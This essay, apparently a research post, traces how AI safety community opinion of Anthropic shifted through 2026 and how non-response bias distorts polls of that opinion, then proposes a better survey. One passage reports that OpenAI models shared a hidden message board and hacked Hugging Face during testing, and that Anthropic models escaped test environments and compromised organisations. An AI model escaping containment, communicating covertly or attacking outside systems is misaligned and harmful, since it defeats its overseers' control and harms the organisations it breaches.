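Mowshowitz has been ambivalent about Anthropic for as long as he has written about it. Reviewing Claude 3 in March 2024, he recalled that his main reaction to the company's founding had been "oh no, another AI lab", and said he had been confused about how to think of it ever since. He thought it had become harder that week to argue that Anthropic were the good guys, but that an ideal Anthropic would have held back only a little more. By October 2026 he was calling it "a frustrating company" that did some things he greatly appreciated and others he found deeply disappointing. Although he had never been a supporter, his criticism had become longer and more specific.

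A September 2026 post by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic saying that AI could kill everyone drew 41 million views. Newton points out that Hubinger had been giving such warnings for years. In a 2022 talk, Hubinger guessed that a model that thought it could kill us would do so.

Other people did change their minds. Remmelt Ellen had for years thought of Dario Amodei as a safety researcher, and was surprised to learn from a book by the journalist Karen Hao how much Amodei had contributed to scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3. Ellen's harsh 2025 essay is therefore based on information about earlier events that was new to Ellen.

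*What just happened?*, an essay on how AI companies turned alignment research towards making models more capable, describes its writer's change of heart. The writer looked up an old post about OpenAI and found that they had strongly downvoted it, probably for fear of alienating the company. They were "viscerally horrified" by how sycophantic they had been. The essay also discusses Anthropic and DeepMind, but the downvoted post was about OpenAI, so the episode is evidence of a changed attitude towards AI labs more than of a new verdict on Anthropic.

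At least one person has moved the other way. A blogger who used to criticise Anthropic heavily now calls that criticism a mistake, and advises capabilities researchers who refuse to leave the field to work there, with DeepMind as second choice. The blogger compares Anthropic favourably with its rivals, citing its many safety-minded staff, better safety culture, and record of making sacrifices to show that it cares.

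It is hard to tell whether MIRI's staff changed their minds about Anthropic during this period. Jaan Tallinn discussed his investment in Anthropic with Soares and Yudkowsky around the time he made it, so they had presumably thought about the company by then. But Bensinger and Soares made their detailed public accusations in 2026. Given their general view of superintelligence, there is little reason to think they ever expected Anthropic to succeed.

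| Person | Earlier | Later | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Alexander | 2022: Anthropic will probably go wrong, but shaming careful labs would backfire | 2026: careful labs should not stop alone | Little on the labs; keener on a global pause |
| Mowshowitz | 2024: dismayed by its founding and confused since | 2026: the best available, but insufficient | Little; more detailed criticism |
| Habryka | 2024: it has done a lot of harm | 2026: more people near the top have reasonable beliefs | Slightly warmer about some people, with no retraction |
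| Hubinger | 2022: a model that could kill us probably would | 2026: more than a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade | None evident |
| Remmelt Ellen | For years: Amodei is a safety researcher | 2025: he and his colleagues accelerated AI | Against the company |
| Zarkesh | 2024: the founders would make sacrifices for safety | 2026: its net impact is hard to justify | Against the company |
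| Soares and Bensinger | Present methods of building superintelligence would kill everyone | 2026: the same, with specific charges against Anthropic | Spoke up later |

### The promise not to push the frontier

The release of Claude 3 in March 2024 started the longest-running argument about whether Anthropic keeps its word. Many people in AI safety had believed that the company would train frontier models for research but let others release the most capable products first, which would give its competitors less reason to hurry. Anthropic announced that Claude 3 beat rival models on most of the common benchmarks.

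The evidence for a promise comes largely from private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, understood from Amodei that the company was committed to "not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". After discussing the subject with Amodei at some length in October 2022, the writer Gwern similarly understood that Anthropic would invest heavily and keep up with the leaders, but release only second-best models and wait for someone else to move first. Samin later reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive at the early Anthropic investor FTX, had also come away thinking this was a commitment.

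In public Amodei was less definite. He said on a podcast that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or trying to build models far bigger than those of other organisations. But in a leaked pitch deck for investors, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

Gwern thought Amodei could have meant both, since a company might keep pace with the leader in private, sell slightly weaker models, and still be so far ahead of newcomers that they gave up. A critic found it hard to believe that anyone would invest billions in a company that had promised never to sell a better product than its main competitor. The reply was that another startup, evidently OpenAI, had raised tens of billions while asking investors to think of the money as something like a donation.

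Hubinger, by contrast, recalled that when he was trying to understand Anthropic's strategy before he joined, he never got the impression that it would refuse to advance the state of the art. He thought the company had planned to consider each release carefully, and had since made that plan more explicit in its responsible scaling policy of September 2023, under which it could build and release stronger models as long as it met the policy's safety commitments. Critics replied that few readers of the policy would have realised that Anthropic was dropping an earlier restraint.

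Claude 3 also probably didn't move the frontier much. Anthropic mainly compared it with the original GPT-4 from March 2023. A LessWrong user gathered scores for later versions and found that the GPT-4 released in November 2023 beat the largest Claude 3 model on every benchmark where both had scores. Claude 3 may well have been ahead on a set of graduate-level science questions, but the newer GPT-4 had no score there. One critic thought Anthropic's announcement was misleading because the company had either exaggerated its lead or moved the frontier after leading people to think it wouldn't.

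Another LessWrong user later listed the possible explanations. Moskovitz and Gwern might have read too much into what they heard, or Amodei might have explained himself badly, changed his mind, chosen vague words on purpose, lied, or deceived himself. The user had once raised the matter with several Anthropic employees at a social event. They agreed it was odd and the conversation moved on, which the user came to regret.

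Several people got the same impression from Amodei or Anthropic, so he probably did encourage it. Hubinger's recollection suggests that Anthropic never had an internal rule to that effect. So "broken promise" is too strong on this evidence, but Anthropic benefited from a belief it could easily have corrected.

The dispute hurt trust in Anthropic more than it raised estimates of the harm the company was doing. Voters in the LessWrong poll that month mostly rejected the claim that releasing Claude 3 had increased AI risk. But one participant in the dispute, who reportedly shared technical ideas with Anthropic from time to time, planned to stop for a while and see how things worked out. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet a few months later, a writer on the EA Forum accepted that the company might reasonably not feel bound by something it had never promised in public, but was disappointed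 that it still had not said what its commitments were.

Some defences of Claude 3 also depended on facts that later changed. One EA Forum writer thought Claude 3 was not far enough ahead to give OpenAI much reason to do anything drastic, but that a much stronger model might lead OpenAI to move people and computing power into capabilities. By 2025, according to Samin, Anthropic's releases were routinely pushing the frontier. Someone who accepted that defence in 2024 could be much more worried now by the same reasoning.

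### From early support to the delayed training run

Anthropic began with much goodwill. In his 2022 essay, Alexander wrote that most of the $580 million Anthropic had just raised came from rationalists and effective altruists who believed its pitch about safety. Ellen recalls that influential people in the community also encouraged engineers to apply. But some people already disagreed. In an early LessWrong exchange about how to reduce AI risk, a commenter argued that a careful lab at the frontier makes the leader "feel the heat" and so speeds everyone up. The person who replied had heard similar things from many people but did not understand the position.

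The critical essays of 2025 collected complaints previously scattered through comment threads. Samin compared Anthropic's statements over time. In March 2023 the company said it should always act as though alignment might be extremely hard, until it had enough evidence otherwise. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would be unable to control the technology. One reader said Samin's material counted against the justifications for Anthropic that Carlsmith and others had recently given. Carlsmith had announced that he was joining the company that November, so Anthropic could still recruit a philosopher who had thought hard about whether to join, even as its reputation fell among some people.

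Anthropic revised its scaling policy in February 2026, dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally. At about the same time, its clash with the US Department of War over the military use of Claude won it sympathy. Officials were considering declaring the company a supply chain risk, and prediction markets put the chance of this at 22 to 37 per cent. Mowshowitz thought Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek were obviously larger supply chain risks.

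The events that alarmed people most in the summer of 2026 happened at OpenAI. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that it found out only after its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic might have looked better by comparison if its own models had not also escaped from test environments and compromised at least three organisations. Those incidents were in the letter to Congress that Calvin complained about and Anthropic later walked back.

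Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew far more attention than any earlier criticism. His first post had 159 million views, while Mrinank Sharma's departure in February had caused what Newton calls "a minor stir". Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace came out four days after Coxon's post and did not convince everyone. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) objected that the heads of the leading labs had signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023 and then sped up. He added that they had released stronger models again since agreeing to slow down. He traced the pattern at Anthropic back to Claude 3 and advised people to ignore whatever the labs say about risk. The post scored only 27 points on LessWrong, so it is evidence of how old grievances affect the way people read new promises, but not of how many people hold those grievances.

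The draft federal bill that leaked in October reduced support for Anthropic among policy advocates who had been inclined to work with it. Amodei won back a little of that support with a long public answer to Nathan Calvin. He thanked Calvin, admitted some mistakes, and wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost daily. Mowshowitz disagreed with parts of the answer but thought it "amazingly great" that Amodei had given one.

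Nolan reports that some prominent people who had once been sympathetic to Anthropic had openly broken with it by the time its shares began trading in November. The Center for AI Safety announced its support for the MisAnthropic Statement the day before trading began.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next large training run by at least six weeks. The announcement got a mixed reception. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. They believe that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, and they want AI research and development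 to pause as soon as possible. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

| Date | Event | Apparent effect on Anthropic's standing in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | Founding, first funding and first models | High, with some early dissent |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 and the dispute over the frontier | Lower trust |
| 2025 | Critical essays by Ellen and Samin | Lower among their readers |
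| February 2026 | Revised scaling policy | Lower |
| Early 2026 | Clash with the Department of War | Higher |
| September 2026 | Coxon's resignation | Lower, and much more public |
| October 2026 | Leaked draft bill | Lower, partly offset by Amodei's reply |
| November 2026 | Share listing and MisAnthropic Statement | Open breach with some former allies |
| 30 November 2026 | Delayed training run | Slightly higher |

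The last column is a judgement based on written reactions. Nobody measured opinion before and after any of these events. Four of them fell within three months, so their effects would be hard to separate even with good polling.

### Did people change their minds?

Some people certainly changed their minds. Zarkesh is the clearest case, because the letter describes both the original belief and its loss. Ellen and Nolan's former sympathisers are also examples. These changes usually have an identifiable cause, such as time spent inside the company or a book about its founders.

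The people with the longest public records moved much less. In 2022, Alexander expected Anthropic to go wrong. Mowshowitz disliked the idea of another lab from the start, and Habryka's verdict in early 2024 was as severe as anything he has published since. If a large share of the community had switched from support to opposition, more of its most prolific writers would probably have switched too.

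Personal accounts are also a biased sample of how people changed their minds. Newspapers want the story of someone who leaves Anthropic in distress, but a person who gradually comes to think a little better of the company may mention it in a blog post that few people read. More people than the record suggests may share the blogger's regret at having been too critical.

### Did different people start speaking?

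Public opinion can appear to turn against a company even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 1,000 people follow Anthropic closely, and the same 300 think it does net harm in both 2023 and 2026. If 10% of each side speaks publicly in 2023, readers see 30 critics and 70 supporters. If 40% of critics but still only 10% of supporters speak publicly in 2026, readers see 120 critics and 70 supporters.

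Some of the later criticism drew on older views and experiences. The reply in the early exchange about careful labs shows that the argument about racing was already common, though few people had written it up at length. Vendrov published his account of fear and greed at Anthropic three years after the experience. MIRI's staff added detailed charges against the company to a position they had held for years. Hubinger repeated his old warning to a much larger audience.

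Criticism of Anthropic also spread to people outside AI safety. Only about a quarter of the 92 people named on *The MisAnthropic Statement* when it appeared work on AI safety. Steven Pinker's signature reflects this spread, but it isn't evidence that anyone in AI safety had changed their mind.

Some of the movement within the safety community is harder to explain this way. Nolan describes people who broke with a company they had treated as an ally, and Zarkesh had worked there. Some people are still willing to speak in Anthropic's favour or against its harshest critics, although doing so can be unpleasant. Pace finds Alexander's position distasteful but acknowledges that he is facing a lot of criticism from people he respects.

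### Did the question change?

In 2022 people mostly compared Anthropic with other companies. Alexander asked whether it would be better for OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook in 2044, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because they believed they could do better. By 2026 many critics were asking whether any company's precautions were good enough. Someone who always thought that Anthropic was more careful than OpenAI but that its safety work was inadequate for superintelligence would have sounded like a supporter in 2022 and a critic in 2026.

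The danger had also come to seem much closer. Mowshowitz wrote that after the Hugging Face incident "a lot of people have grown far more alarmed", and Newton thinks AI felt less serious in 2022, when the public could not yet use Claude. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that recent months had convinced him that investing in safety was no longer enough and that developers also had to slow the growth of capability. Critics could then judge Anthropic by its chief executive's own standard, as Soares roughly did two months later.

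Lifland's response to the training delay shows how much expectations have risen. In 2023, the people who had backed Anthropic would probably have been delighted to see a leading company delay its next model by six weeks for safety. Lifland found the delay far too short, because he thinks the world needs years.

Many people still prefer Anthropic to OpenAI, but some have come to see it less favorably by comparison. CA23 rejects Anthropic's strategy but finds its models better behaved than OpenAI's, and the expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index still ranked Anthropic first in July 2026, though by a smaller margin than before. However, a LessWrong commenter judged Anthropic more harmful than OpenAI as early as April 2025, and Steven Adler says many researchers he knows now consider it the company most likely to get everyone killed. A higher standard for the whole industry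 can't explain why Anthropic has fallen relative to OpenAI in some people's judgment, but its rise to the front of the AI race might.

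## Who is missing from the counts

Every count of opinion about Anthropic leaves some people out, and their views often differ from those of the people counted. The table lists seven reasons people are left out and the direction in which each probably skews the result. Nobody appears to have measured the size of these effects for opinions of Anthropic, so the directions are inferred, mostly from what people stand to gain or lose.

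| Source of bias | Probable direction |
|---|---|
| Forum readership | Against Anthropic on LessWrong |
| Public reacts under one's own name | For Anthropic among people who may want its jobs or money; perhaps against it among forum regulars |
| Invitation lists | Towards the organisers' own circle, which at the 2026 summit probably favoured Anthropic |
| Staff who hold shares or cannot speak freely | For Anthropic when they speak; against it when a poll misses them |
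| Hope of Anthropic-linked money | For Anthropic |
| Ties to rival companies | Against Anthropic |
| Wider reach of angry posts | Against Anthropic |

### Forum readers and invited guests

LessWrong's regular users tend to share much of MIRI's pessimism, while effective altruist gatherings can lean the other way. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. A show of hands about Anthropic there would have included many people judging their own employer.

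Invitation lists are harder to assess from outside. A commenter on the 2026 summit survey suggested checking whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics from each camp, such as Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US, or Yudkowsky and Habryka. The commenter guessed the summit would do moderately well. This is a good test for a question about Anthropic, because a list can include every camp and still leave out the people in each who dislike the company most.

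Two 2021 surveys about AI risk give some idea of how much the results depend on who responds. Bensinger asked 44 people, mostly from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and a few research groups, how likely it was that AI systems would ruin humanity's future by failing to do what their operators intended. The mean answer was 40 per cent, but MIRI's staff averaged 80 and OpenAI's 21. The other survey had 75 respondents and a mean of 23 per cent, even though its question covered more kinds of catastrophe.

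MIRI's staff made up five of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, and one of 43 in the other survey. Removing those five would lower Bensinger's mean only from 40 to about 35 per cent, so they account for less than a third of the gap between the two surveys. The surveys also went to different organisations, and the second offered 14 answer options below 10 per cent but only two above 90, which may have made low answers seem normal.

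### Speaking under one's own name

LessWrong reacts are public, so people with ties to Anthropic have a reason not to mark a harsh statement about the company with "agree". Users who think fairly well of the company might also prefer to keep quiet, because the forum's head is a prominent critic of it.

By late July 2026, 1,134 people had signed a public statement by AI company employees on pacing AI development. Almost a quarter of them, 267, signed anonymously. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist had both signed by name, so employees at their companies could sign without disagreeing with them. Even more people would presumably want anonymity before saying that their employer does net harm.

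Survey researchers have found that privacy can make people more candid. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) asked University of Maryland graduates about matters such as poor grades and checked the answers against university records. Graduates admitted more of these embarrassing facts on a web form than to a telephone interviewer.

The evidence from AI safety is less clear. After Bensinger's survey, one commenter recalled giving lower odds than usual of advanced AI arriving soon when talking to people who might be put off by high ones. But three other anonymous surveys had produced notably lower estimates of AI risk than Bensinger's, so anonymity alone can't explain his high figure.

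### Staff who hold shares

Carlsmith's essay on joining Anthropic is unusually frank about the company's dangers, and he stressed that he spoke only for himself. But he showed it to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. Outsiders cannot know what other employees chose to leave out of similar posts, or chose not to write at all.

Money gives staff another reason for caution. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), so they can do little to protect themselves if the price falls before then. Jacob Coxon, who left two months before his shares would have vested, told Mills that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which few people who have worked there can say. One current employee considered irrevocably committing all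 their shares to charity so that at least one member of staff would be visibly free of this bias, but did not.

Favourable opinions can go unstated too. An Anthropic employee replied to Remmelt Ellen's critical 2025 essay that many of its factual claims were wrong. The employee had detailed views, based partly on non-public information, but no time to set them out, so readers saw only a brief disagreement. If a forum poll attracts few such employees, its result will be too critical, even though the employees who do speak publicly may be too favourable.

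### Groups that hope for Anthropic's money

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which AsiaOne values at $112 billion at the offering price. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees may also become large donors, and the company matches their gifts of shares. Much of this money may go to global health or never arrive, but a safety group planning its budget still has an obvious reason not to offend potential donors.

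Donors can have this effect without threatening anyone. A LessWrong user argued that people who wanted grants from Open Philanthropy had to avoid embarrassing it or annoying its possible allies, although it would never directly ask them to. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a 2026 essay on the EA Forum, makes a similar argument about Anthropic's staff. Because they share friends, information, advisers and a financial interest in the company, the essay expects their donations to favour similar groups even if they never coordinate. It acknowledges that some employees are critical of Anthropic and may fund campaigners for a pause, just as people at drug companies give to groups that criticise the industry.

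Some organisations have rules against such conflicts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from lab employees when Transformer checked in early 2026.

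The Center for AI Safety later organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, so the prospect of donations does not silence everyone. It may have more influence on the groups most likely to receive them. Transformer expects evaluators and alignment researchers to be among those groups, and MIRI and PauseAI to get little. If that is right, most public criticism of Anthropic will come from the groups with the least to lose, and it will look more like a fringe opinion than it is.

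Campaigners already suspect existing funders of favouring the company. Elmore has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. AsiaOne reports that they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit from it personally. This removes the motive of personal gain, but the nonprofit would presumably still have more to give away if the shares rose. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, as it discloses.)

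Anthropic also gives money directly. By July 2026 it had given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards, as Anthropic (2026) announced. A survey that asked only about grants from individual donors would not count this funding.

### Rivals and angry posts

People who work for Anthropic's competitors, or own shares in them, have the opposite interest. Some of the statement's signatories run other AI companies, and OpenAI's staff might be glad to see a rival's reputation suffer. A survey that recorded only whether someone worked at an AI lab would group these people with Anthropic's employees. Among the signatories of the July statement on pacing, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI and 191 at Google, so a sample described only as "lab staff" can contain large groups with conflicting interests.

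Ties to a company may matter less for opinions about AI in general. Alexander argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried about AI as those inside them. But loyalty and rivalry should have the most influence on opinions about a particular company, and his evidence doesn't cover such opinions.

Angry or alarming posts affect what people think the community believes, even when there is no poll. Newton reported that Coxon's resignation post got 159 million views, and a quiet decision to stay at Anthropic attracts far less attention.

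Research on whether anger itself spreads faster has had mixed results. Brady and colleagues (2017) studied about half a million tweets on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that carried both moral judgement and emotion was associated with about 20 per cent more retweets. Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) found no consistent effect in other collections of tweets. Coxon's post might also have spread because he had just given up a valuable job, regardless of its wording.

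### Two reports of hidden opinion

In November 2026 Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, said that some safety groups had privately supported the MisAnthropic Statement but had not signed because they feared for their relationships or funding. His account fits the financial pressures described above, but he was promoting the statement and had an interest in making its support seem wider. Some groups may also have told the organisers that they agreed but couldn't sign because this was easier than explaining what they thought was wrong with the text.

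An independent researcher could check Hendrycks's claim by asking him which groups he approached, then surveying their staff anonymously about each sentence of the statement. He would be right if most agreed with it and gave fear as their reason for not signing, but if most objected to the wording, he would have mistaken politeness for support. The researcher should also record how many people replied from each group, since a director's private agreement does not show what the rest of the staff think.

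Max Tegmark has suggested a more direct method. When promoting a 2025 statement on superintelligence, he said that an employee of a leading AI company would have signed if he hadn't feared it would hurt his career. Tegmark invited others in his position to email him privately and promise to sign if a chosen number of colleagues did too. If safety groups made such promises about the MisAnthropic Statement, then signed once enough others had, this would be strong evidence that fear had held them back, but not that they thought Anthropic did net harm.

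Steven Adler told Nolan that many individual researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to kill everyone. Adler used to work at OpenAI and co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, so he probably knows many people in the field. But he did not say how many he meant, and people often have friends who agree with them. Researchers in AE Studio's survey also misjudged their own colleagues' views on a much more basic question.

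An anonymous survey of a random sample of safety researchers could confirm Adler's claim for the field, though not for his own acquaintances. It should ask which company is most likely to cause human extinction, how likely each company is to build superintelligence first, and how dangerous it would be if that company did. Suppose a respondent gives Anthropic a 50 per cent chance of being first and a 20 per cent chance of causing extinction if it is, and gives OpenAI 30 per cent for each. The respondent would then think Anthropic more likely to cause extinction, at 10 per cent against 9 for OpenAI, even though they consider it the safer developer.

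### An invented community of 1,000 people

Two polls of the same community can give opposite answers even if everyone responds truthfully. In an invented example, the AI safety community has 1,000 members, and 47 per cent of them view Anthropic's net impact favourably. An open forum poll draws 5 per cent of lab staff, 10 per cent of independent researchers, 40 per cent of forum regulars and 30 per cent of pause campaigners. A summit survey draws 20 per cent of lab staff and 20 per cent of independent researchers, but only 2 per cent of forum regulars and 2 per cent of pause campaigners.

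| Group | Members | Favourable members | Forum voters (favourable) | Summit respondents (favourable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab staff | 250 | 200 (80%) | 12.5 (10) | 50 (40) |
| Independent researchers | 350 | 175 (50%) | 35 (17.5) | 70 (35) |
| Forum regulars | 250 | 87.5 (35%) | 100 (35) | 5 (1.75) |
| Pause campaigners | 150 | 7.5 (5%) | 45 (2.25) | 3 (0.15) |
| Total | 1,000 | 470 (47%) | 192.5 (64.75) | 128 (76.9) |

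In the forum poll, 64.75 out of 192.5 voters, or about 34 per cent, are favourable. In the summit survey, 76.9 out of 128 are, or about 60 per cent. (The counts include fractions because they are averages over many such polls.) Someone who saw only the forum poll would conclude that the community had turned against Anthropic, while someone who saw only the summit survey would conclude that it supported the company.

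A formula gives the size of the error:

- error = *C* / *r*

Here *r* is the average response rate, and *C* is the covariance between a person's chance of responding and their opinion, counting favourable as 1 and unfavourable as 0. *C* is positive if people with favourable opinions are more likely to respond than people with unfavourable ones. For the forum poll, *C* is −0.0257 and *r* is 0.1925, so the error is about −13 percentage points. For the summit survey, *C* is 0.0167 and *r* is 0.128, so the error is about +13 percentage points.

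The formula also shows why more replies may not reduce the bias. If every group's response rate in the forum poll doubled, *C* and *r* would both double, and the result would still be 34 per cent. Groves and Peytcheva (2008) compared 59 studies of non-response and found that the response rate was a poor guide to the size of the bias. To reduce it, the organisers would need to get a larger share of the replies from under-represented groups.

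### When reweighting works

Pollsters often correct for uneven response by giving more weight to groups with too few respondents. In the invented community, they would multiply the favourable share in each group by that group's share of all members and add the results. Both polls would then produce the correct figure of 47 per cent (0.25 × 80 + 0.35 × 50 + 0.25 × 35 + 0.15 × 5).

This requires knowing the size of each group, which nobody knows for the real community. Even with accurate data on what people think, the pollsters would get 39.5 per cent if they thought there were 150 lab staff and 250 pause campaigners when the true numbers were the other way round. With the same data, they would get 36 per cent if they decided that lab staff did not belong to the AI safety community.

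Small groups of respondents can also distort the overall result. Only three pause campaigners responded to the summit survey, so each has to represent 50 people. If just one of the three were favourable, campaigners would add five points to the overall result, when they should add less than one.

Reweighting also assumes that the people who respond resemble those in their group who don't. Suppose lab staff with an unfavourable view are afraid to vote in the forum poll, so only 1 per cent of them do, compared with 6 per cent of their favourable colleagues. Among independent researchers, 14 per cent of those with a favourable view vote, but only 6 per cent of the others do, because they worry about funding. Each group has as many voters as before, but now 96 per cent of the lab staff who vote and 70 per cent of the independent researchers who vote are favourable.

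The unweighted poll would now show 38 per cent, nine points too low. Reweighting would raise this to 58 per cent, 11 points too high. The correction makes the result worse because it gives extra weight to the groups whose critics kept quiet. If Hendrycks is right about fear among safety groups, this could happen with a real poll about Anthropic.

### A survey that would answer the question

A better survey would start with a list of the people whose opinion it is meant to measure. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers who had presented papers at large conferences. Anyone can check a list drawn from published papers, and organisers can use it to calculate what share of the people they invited did not respond. AI safety has no such obvious list, but organisers could combine people who had recently published safety papers, staff of named organisations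 and people who had received safety grants. They could then invite a random sample and publish the results with and without lab staff's answers.

An outside research group should run the poll, since respondents might not trust Anthropic, Lightcone or the Center for AI Safety with their answers. The group should store names separately from answers. It should avoid publishing results for very small categories, because a philosopher who joined Anthropic in late 2025, for example, would be easy to identify.

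If some people still don't trust the promise of anonymity, the organisers could use a list experiment. Half the respondents see four unrelated statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four and a fifth, "Anthropic has done more harm than good". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.3, about 40 per cent agree with the fifth statement, though nobody has revealed their own answer. But with 500 people in each half and a standard deviation of one statement, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, compared with three for asking all 1,000 directly.

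The survey should ask separately whether Anthropic's existence has been good for the world, how it compares with its rivals, how well it has behaved, whether people should work there, and whether it will be good for the world from now on. Someone like Mowshowitz could then rank Anthropic above its rivals and still fault its conduct, without averaging the two into one answer. The question about its existence should specify an alternative for comparison, such as a world in which the founders had stayed at OpenAI. It should also ask separately whether the effect is good or bad, how large it is, and how confident the respondent is.

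Respondents should also report their employer, any shares they hold in AI companies, any recent grants from Anthropic-linked donors, and whether they hope to apply for such grants. The organisers could then compare the answers of people who hope to apply with those of people in similar jobs who don't. Any difference might not be caused by the money, since people who already like Anthropic may be more willing to seek it.

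The organisers could offer to pay a random sample of the people who ignored the first invitation to answer two short questions. Without a follow-up like this, the uncertainty could be very large. If 60 per cent of those invited respond and half of the respondents are favourable, the favourable share of everyone invited could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent, depending on what the other 40 per cent think.

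The organisers should repeat the survey every year with the same questions. Asking the same people again would show who had changed their minds, and including new people would show how the community's membership had changed. A first round before spring 2027 would reach many Anthropic employees before they can sell most of their shares. If they became more critical after selling, and researchers elsewhere did not, the shares would be a likely reason for the change.
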